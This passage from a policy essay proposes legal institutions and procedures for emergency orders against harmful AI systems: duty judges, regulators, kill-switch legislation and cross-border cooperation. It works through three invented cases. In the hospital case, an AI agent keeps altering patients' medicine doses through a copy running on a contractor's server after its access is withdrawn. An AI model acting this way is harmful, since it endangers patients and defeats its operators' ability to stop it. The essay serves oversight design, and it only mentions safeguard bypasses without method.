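A tribunal limited to AI would have to turn away a candidate whose old interviews were spliced into a damaging sentence without AI, even though that candidate needs help just as quickly. The parties could also spend the first afternoon arguing about whether the editing software counts as AI. And the tribunal might have little to do between elections. British Columbia avoided that problem by giving its few intimate-image cases to a tribunal that already handled thousands of other disputes.

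An American tribunal would be hard to protect from the president. In Trump v. Slaughter (June 29, 2026), the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) discusses the ruling alongside SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), which moved certain civil-penalty cases from agencies' own judges to courts with juries. The president could therefore dismiss a member of an executive-branch tribunal who ruled against the White House, and the tribunal might have to sue to collect a fine.

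### Duty judges

Judges in existing courts usually have secure jobs, and they can give orders to a cloud company as easily as to a newspaper. Their main weakness is that they are slow. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that the New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026, with no end in sight. Wilf-Townsend argues that delay also changes results, because a judge will hesitate to forbid a practice after companies have invested vast sums in it. But he does not think courts have to be slow, and notes that Anthropic quickly won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon.

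A duty judge with engineers on call could work at that speed. The engineers would do the job of Dominguez Braswell's advisory tribunal. They might report whether other public models can write the same exploit code, and leave the ruling to the judge. Keeping one judge available at all hours takes at least five judges, since a week has 168 hours and each might work 35. The engineers need a similar rota.

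Judges also have to wait for someone to bring a case. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI-related opinions from US federal courts, found mostly disputes between companies over intellectual property and consumer protection. Arbitration clauses and standing rules, which require a plaintiff to have enough at stake to sue, often ended claims before a judge considered the harm. If an AI agent nearly causes a disaster, there may be nobody with standing to sue.

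### A regulator with court review

A regulator can act on a near miss, before anyone is harmed. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an American agency that would check a reported danger within 72 hours, impose a temporary measure if necessary, and give written findings within 30 days. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The agency could work this fast because it would have tested the model before release and would only have to check one new claim. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

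This would be a large improvement on the Fable letter, but a restriction could still last 30 days before anyone had to explain it in full, which is longer than the 18 days the Fable dispute took. A 72-hour review is also too slow for an agent that is still running. Rasser would build the agency around the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped version.

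What happens when the body misses a deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI because a developer could release its model if the tests ran late. Under such a rule, developers benefit when the agency is understaffed. Letting a stop order lapse when the body misses its deadline is easier to defend, because users would otherwise lose access to a running service for as long as the body delayed.

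Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency should have to sue for any remedy. It could act first if a catastrophe were imminent, but the measure would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is a good rule, although Anthropic is one of the companies it would protect. Anthropic also suggests letting the agency act only on listed failings, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment. That goes too far. Amazon's report of the Fable bypass, for example, would not have been enough by itself to let the agency act.

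Perez would let the agency that oversees an AI system give emergency orders to the companies whose services the system relies on, including computing providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and expire unless the agency showed again that it was needed. His proposal fits runaway agents best, since their developer may not control every machine involved.

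One regulator need not cover every sector. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the Canadian researcher Taylor Owen expected different regulators to oversee AI in different sectors, and preferred an online-harms regulator for consumer products. Medical regulators know more about hospitals than a general AI agency would, but victims need a single telephone number they can call at any hour.

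### Private panels

A proposal in Lawfare would have AI companies set up internal courts to decide how their models should interpret ambiguous rules, with the rulings building up into a kind of common law. This could make a chatbot's behavior more consistent, and a company could start without waiting for legislation. An internal court would not help someone whose computer the company's agent had broken into, because that person needs a judge the company did not appoint. Panels that both sides choose by contract work better, but only for disputes between those two sides.

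| Model | Can bind a stranger? | Can act without a complaint? | Technical staff | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist tribunal | Yes, within its statute | No | Built in | Appointment and dismissal |
| Duty judges | Yes | No | Only if the court hires them | Choice of judge |
| Regulator | Yes, within its statute | Yes | Built in | Ministers and industry |
| Private panel | No | Only if the contract allows it | Chosen by the parties | Whoever pays |

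Regulators should investigate cases and duty judges should decide them. A regulator could suspend an account or one function of a system for 24 hours on its own authority, but it would have to apply to a duty judge immediately. The regulator should have no such power over speech. Businesses could still agree on private adjudicators for their own disputes.

### Complaints and hearings

The body should accept complaints from people shown in a recording or harmed by a system, whoever runs the affected computers, the developer's employees, and nonprofits acting for groups of victims. People notice a lot that software misses. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator only has to take a complaint into account. Perez would instead require a reasoned decision by a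 fixed date whenever a business using a system had credible evidence of danger.

Definitions of an AI incident still differ, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it is unclear whether one fault that occurs in many places counts as one incident or several. A duty judge needs a narrower test, met only when serious, irreparable harm is under way or likely within days and an order could still reduce it. The test should cover false recordings, sexual images shared without consent, and dangerous automated systems, whether or not the software counts as AI. Perez observes that someone refused a loan by an algorithm wants a new decision, not a halt to the model, so that case can go to another body.

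The judge should normally give the other side at least two hours to respond, by telephone if necessary. The judge could still make an order without notice on the usual grounds, or when waiting could lead to a death. Nude images should also come down before the other side responds. Officeholders complaining about political speech would have to meet the stricter test for false factual claims.

Often only the company can show what its system did. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) offers judges a three-part test for ordering access to such evidence. They assess whether one side has in effect taken private control of the proof, to what extent, and whether the requested access is reasonable. The test is meant for pretrial disputes in ordinary lawsuits, but a duty judge could ask the same questions in an hour. If a company refused reasonable access,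 the judge could hold that against it.

### The order itself

An applicant should have to explain why the next narrower order would not work. Labeling content should be considered before removing it, suspending one account before disabling a function, and disabling a function before shutting down a whole service. If several companies must act, the order should name them all and state which acts first. The companies also need a way to verify that the order is real. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks is as easy to take over as to stop, and a forged stop order sent to a hospital could be as dangerous as the AI agent it targets.

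One paragraph of reasons is enough when a judge first issues an emergency order, provided the judge publishes it within a day and leaves out victims' names and any instructions for an attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US House of Representatives, would require a report to Congress on each order, naming the company, the incident and the action. Customers who lose a service because of an order also need to be able to read the reasons. If the reviewing judges lift an order, the applicant should have to present new evidence to get a similar one.

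### Paying for a wrongful order

Victims usually can't promise to cover the other side's losses, so a public fund should pay a fixed sum to anyone who loses lawful material because of a complaint, unless the complainant lied.

Stopping a large AI service is much more expensive. Wilf-Townsend puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. Losing that revenue for 18 days would cost about $1 billion, roughly 12 times the yearly budget in Rasser's estimate. Anthropic lost only two models in June, so its actual loss was smaller. A regulator that had to pay in full for every honest mistake would be reluctant to stop a large service. It should therefore pay capped compensation when it acted reasonably, and full compensation when it was careless or acted in bad faith. It should pay small customers first. Legion, the startup that sued over Fable, told the court that losing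 the model was making it less viable as a business.

### Conditions for resuming

An order should state what the company has to fix, who will test the repair, and how soon the testers must report their results. If they miss the deadline, the company should be able to ask the judge to let it restart.

The number of tests needed depends on how many people use the system. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But at 100,000 attempts a day, a 1% failure rate would produce 1,000 harmful images daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but people trying to defeat a filter will also invent prompts that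 the testers did not.

### A procedure in four stages

The deadlines below run from the complaint unless the table says otherwise.

| Stage | Deadline | Who decides | Longest order | Proof for one post or account | Proof for a whole service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | 4 hours | One duty judge | Until the full decision | Reason to think the records matter | The same |
| Short interim order | 24 hours, or 48 for a service or function | One duty judge | 72 hours, or 24 for political material | Serious case | More likely than not |
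| Contested hearing | Before the short order expires | The duty judge and two colleagues | 30 days | More likely than not | Highly probable |
| Full decision | Before the 30 days end | Three other judges | Until the danger ends, with a review every 6 months | More likely than not, on full evidence | Highly probable, and no narrower order would work |

A case is serious if it has enough evidence that it might well succeed. The proof required to stop one function of a service falls between the levels in the last two columns. An order lapses if the judges miss the next deadline.

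A broader or longer order requires stronger proof because a mistake would harm more people and harm them more. Two exceptions follow from the error-cost rule. Removing political material should always require that the complaint is more likely right than wrong, because the material can lose most of its value during even a short order. If someone could die, the judge may stop a whole service for 24 hours when the complainant shows only a serious case.

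### Three invented cases

| | Faked recording | Image tool | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Friday, 10:00 | Monday, 09:00 | Sunday, 02:50 |
| Preservation order | Friday, 11:00 | Monday, 13:00 | Sunday, 03:10 |
| Main interim order | Friday, 16:00 | Tuesday, 17:00 | Sunday, 03:30 |
| Contested hearing | Saturday, 13:00 | Friday, 10:00 | Monday, 14:00 |
| Full decision | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 4 weeks later |

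In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account posts audio at 08:00 on Friday, 48 hours before voting starts, in which a candidate for mayor appears to offer to sell a building permit. The candidate swears that she was at a public meeting at the supposed time of the recording and names two witnesses. At 11:00 the judge orders the platform to keep the original file, label the post as disputed and limit its spread. The account's owner does not reply by the 15:00 deadline. By then an examiner has matched several phrases in the audio to an old radio interview. At 16:00 the judge orders the audio removed for 24 hours, with an exception for reporting and criticism. On Saturday three judges extend the order until the polls close.

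The outcome is correct, but much of the harm has already happened, and copies in private messages remain. If the remaining audience halves every six hours, removal at 11:00 would have prevented about 71% of the views, while removal at 16:00 prevents only 40%. The label and the limit on sharing make up some of the difference. For an ordinary post, whose remaining audience halves every 80 minutes, removal at 16:00 prevents less than 2%. The published ruling may then help the candidate more than the removal does, because reporters can quote it before the vote.

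The procedure works worse if a newspaper posts the recording and will not identify its source. If the examiner cannot tell whether the recording is genuine, and the judge thinks there is a 35% chance that it is fake, it stays up with a label. If it is fake, the candidate may lose because of it. A complaint made at 22:00 on Saturday is even harder to handle, because no hearing can take place before voting starts and the duty judge's ruling is effectively final. In the United States, the judge could probably do little more than publish a finding, unless the recording misled people about how to vote.

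Suppose a student finds nude images of herself that a classmate made with a popular photo editor. The judge orders the websites to remove them by 15:00 on Monday, without waiting to hear from the classmate, and gives the company that makes the editor until noon on Tuesday to respond. The court's engineers test the editor on photographs of adult volunteers, and nine of 60 attempts produce a nude image. At 17:00 on Tuesday, the judge suspends all editing of photographs of people for 72 hours. On Friday, the company shows that most of its customers only change backgrounds, so the panel allows those edits again and suspends the rest for 30 days.

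Nineteen days later the repaired tool fails four times in 100,000 tests, and the panel lets the full service resume with monitoring. If users make 5,000 attempts a day to undress someone, the tool would still produce about one such image every five days at that failure rate. An absolute ban would have forced the company to keep lawful editing off indefinitely.

The first order against the tool came 32 hours after the complaint, compared with five weeks for the Grok order in Amsterdam. But a tool that makes 100 such images an hour would have made 3,200 in those 32 hours. The procedure would do much less against an anonymous site abroad, or against a classmate running an open model on a laptop. The judge could order hosts and payment companies to cut off the site, but in the laptop case could only order the classmate to stop.

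**The hospital agent.** At 02:10 on Sunday a nurse notices that an agent managing medicine orders is changing doses in patients' records. The hospital withdraws the agent's password at 02:30, but the changes continue because a copy of the agent on a contractor's server has its own password. The contractor doesn't answer the phone. At 03:30 the judge orders that, as soon as pharmacists have taken over the medicine orders, the cloud company must isolate that server without wiping it and the model's developer must suspend the account. The pharmacists are ready at 04:00, and the changes stop at 04:05.

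If the agent changed two records a minute, it altered about 230 after the nurse noticed. The order can't restore them. Perez's proposals for limiting the damage in advance would help more than a faster judge. Hospitals would keep offline copies of essential records, and would have to maintain a minimum service without AI. The law could also delay certain irreversible actions, for example by requiring a pharmacist to approve a dose change before it takes effect. It would need exceptions for emergencies, when waiting could kill the patient.

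On Monday the developer's logs show that a faulty update caused the changes, and that 30 other hospitals have the same update. The panel finds it highly probable that those hospitals are in danger and orders that the agent's ability to edit records be switched off in all of them within six hours. The agent can still read records. This is the procedure's worst result of the three, because for nearly a day and a half it treated a fault in a shared product as one hospital's problem. Perez would require serious incidents to be reported to the regulator and the provider at the same time. The duty office should also warn every other known user as soon as it gets a credible complaint about a shared system.

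A company that cannot carry out a stop order should face a penalty even if no incident has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act would require shutdown controls to be maintained and impose fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### When the server is abroad

If the contractor's server is in another country, the judge's order may have no force over the company that runs it. Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and others worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

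*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a faster procedure between governments. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The drafters hope this is quick enough that other countries will wait for a ruling before taking protective action. That may be true for a dispute over a secret training project, but it is too slow for a case like the hospital's agent, which could change more than 4,000 records in 36 hours.

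Duty judges in different countries should be able to call one another directly. A judge could recognize a foreign preservation order automatically for a week, since keeping files does little harm. An order to stop a system or remove speech would need a fresh decision under local law and should normally apply only in that country. Rasser wants allied governments to start by recognizing one another's security evaluations and to agree on common test standards later. That would save the second judge from repeating the first one's tests.

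Orders can also do harm abroad. The Fable letter cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau's warning that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight." Foreign hospitals and governments should have a right to speak at the contested hearing, because a judge in Washington might not otherwise hear what they would lose.

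### When emergency powers become routine

Emergency powers tend to last longer than the emergencies that justified them. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. A rapid body's powers could also expand beyond emergencies. Officials might bring ordinary complaints to it because it requires less initial proof, legislators might add new harms after each scandal, and companies might agree to "voluntary" requests to avoid an order.

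Bullock and Winter (2026) argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate very advanced AI now while avoiding heavy rules in the short term. For a rapid body, that would mean hiring the engineers, setting up the rota and running practice cases before giving anyone broad powers to stop models. A body with trained staff and few emergencies might still look for more emergencies to handle. Placing the duty judges in an existing court would reduce this risk, since they would have other work.

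The objection is strong, but a government that lacks a formal power can still improvise one, as the US government did when it used export controls against Fable. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply meaningful standards and a defined process. A statute could require officials to register every informal request to withhold or withdraw a model, so that they could not bypass the judges by telephoning the company.

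The official who sought the first order should never decide whether to renew it. Under the four-stage procedure, an extension requires a new decision by more judges, usually on stronger proof. The statute should expire after three years unless the legislature renews it. Before that vote, the court should publish how many orders it granted and refused, how many lapsed without a hearing, and how many were reversed in the full decision. It should also have outsiders check a random sample of the uncontested orders. If most short orders failed at the first contested hearing, legislators would have good reason to let the power expire.
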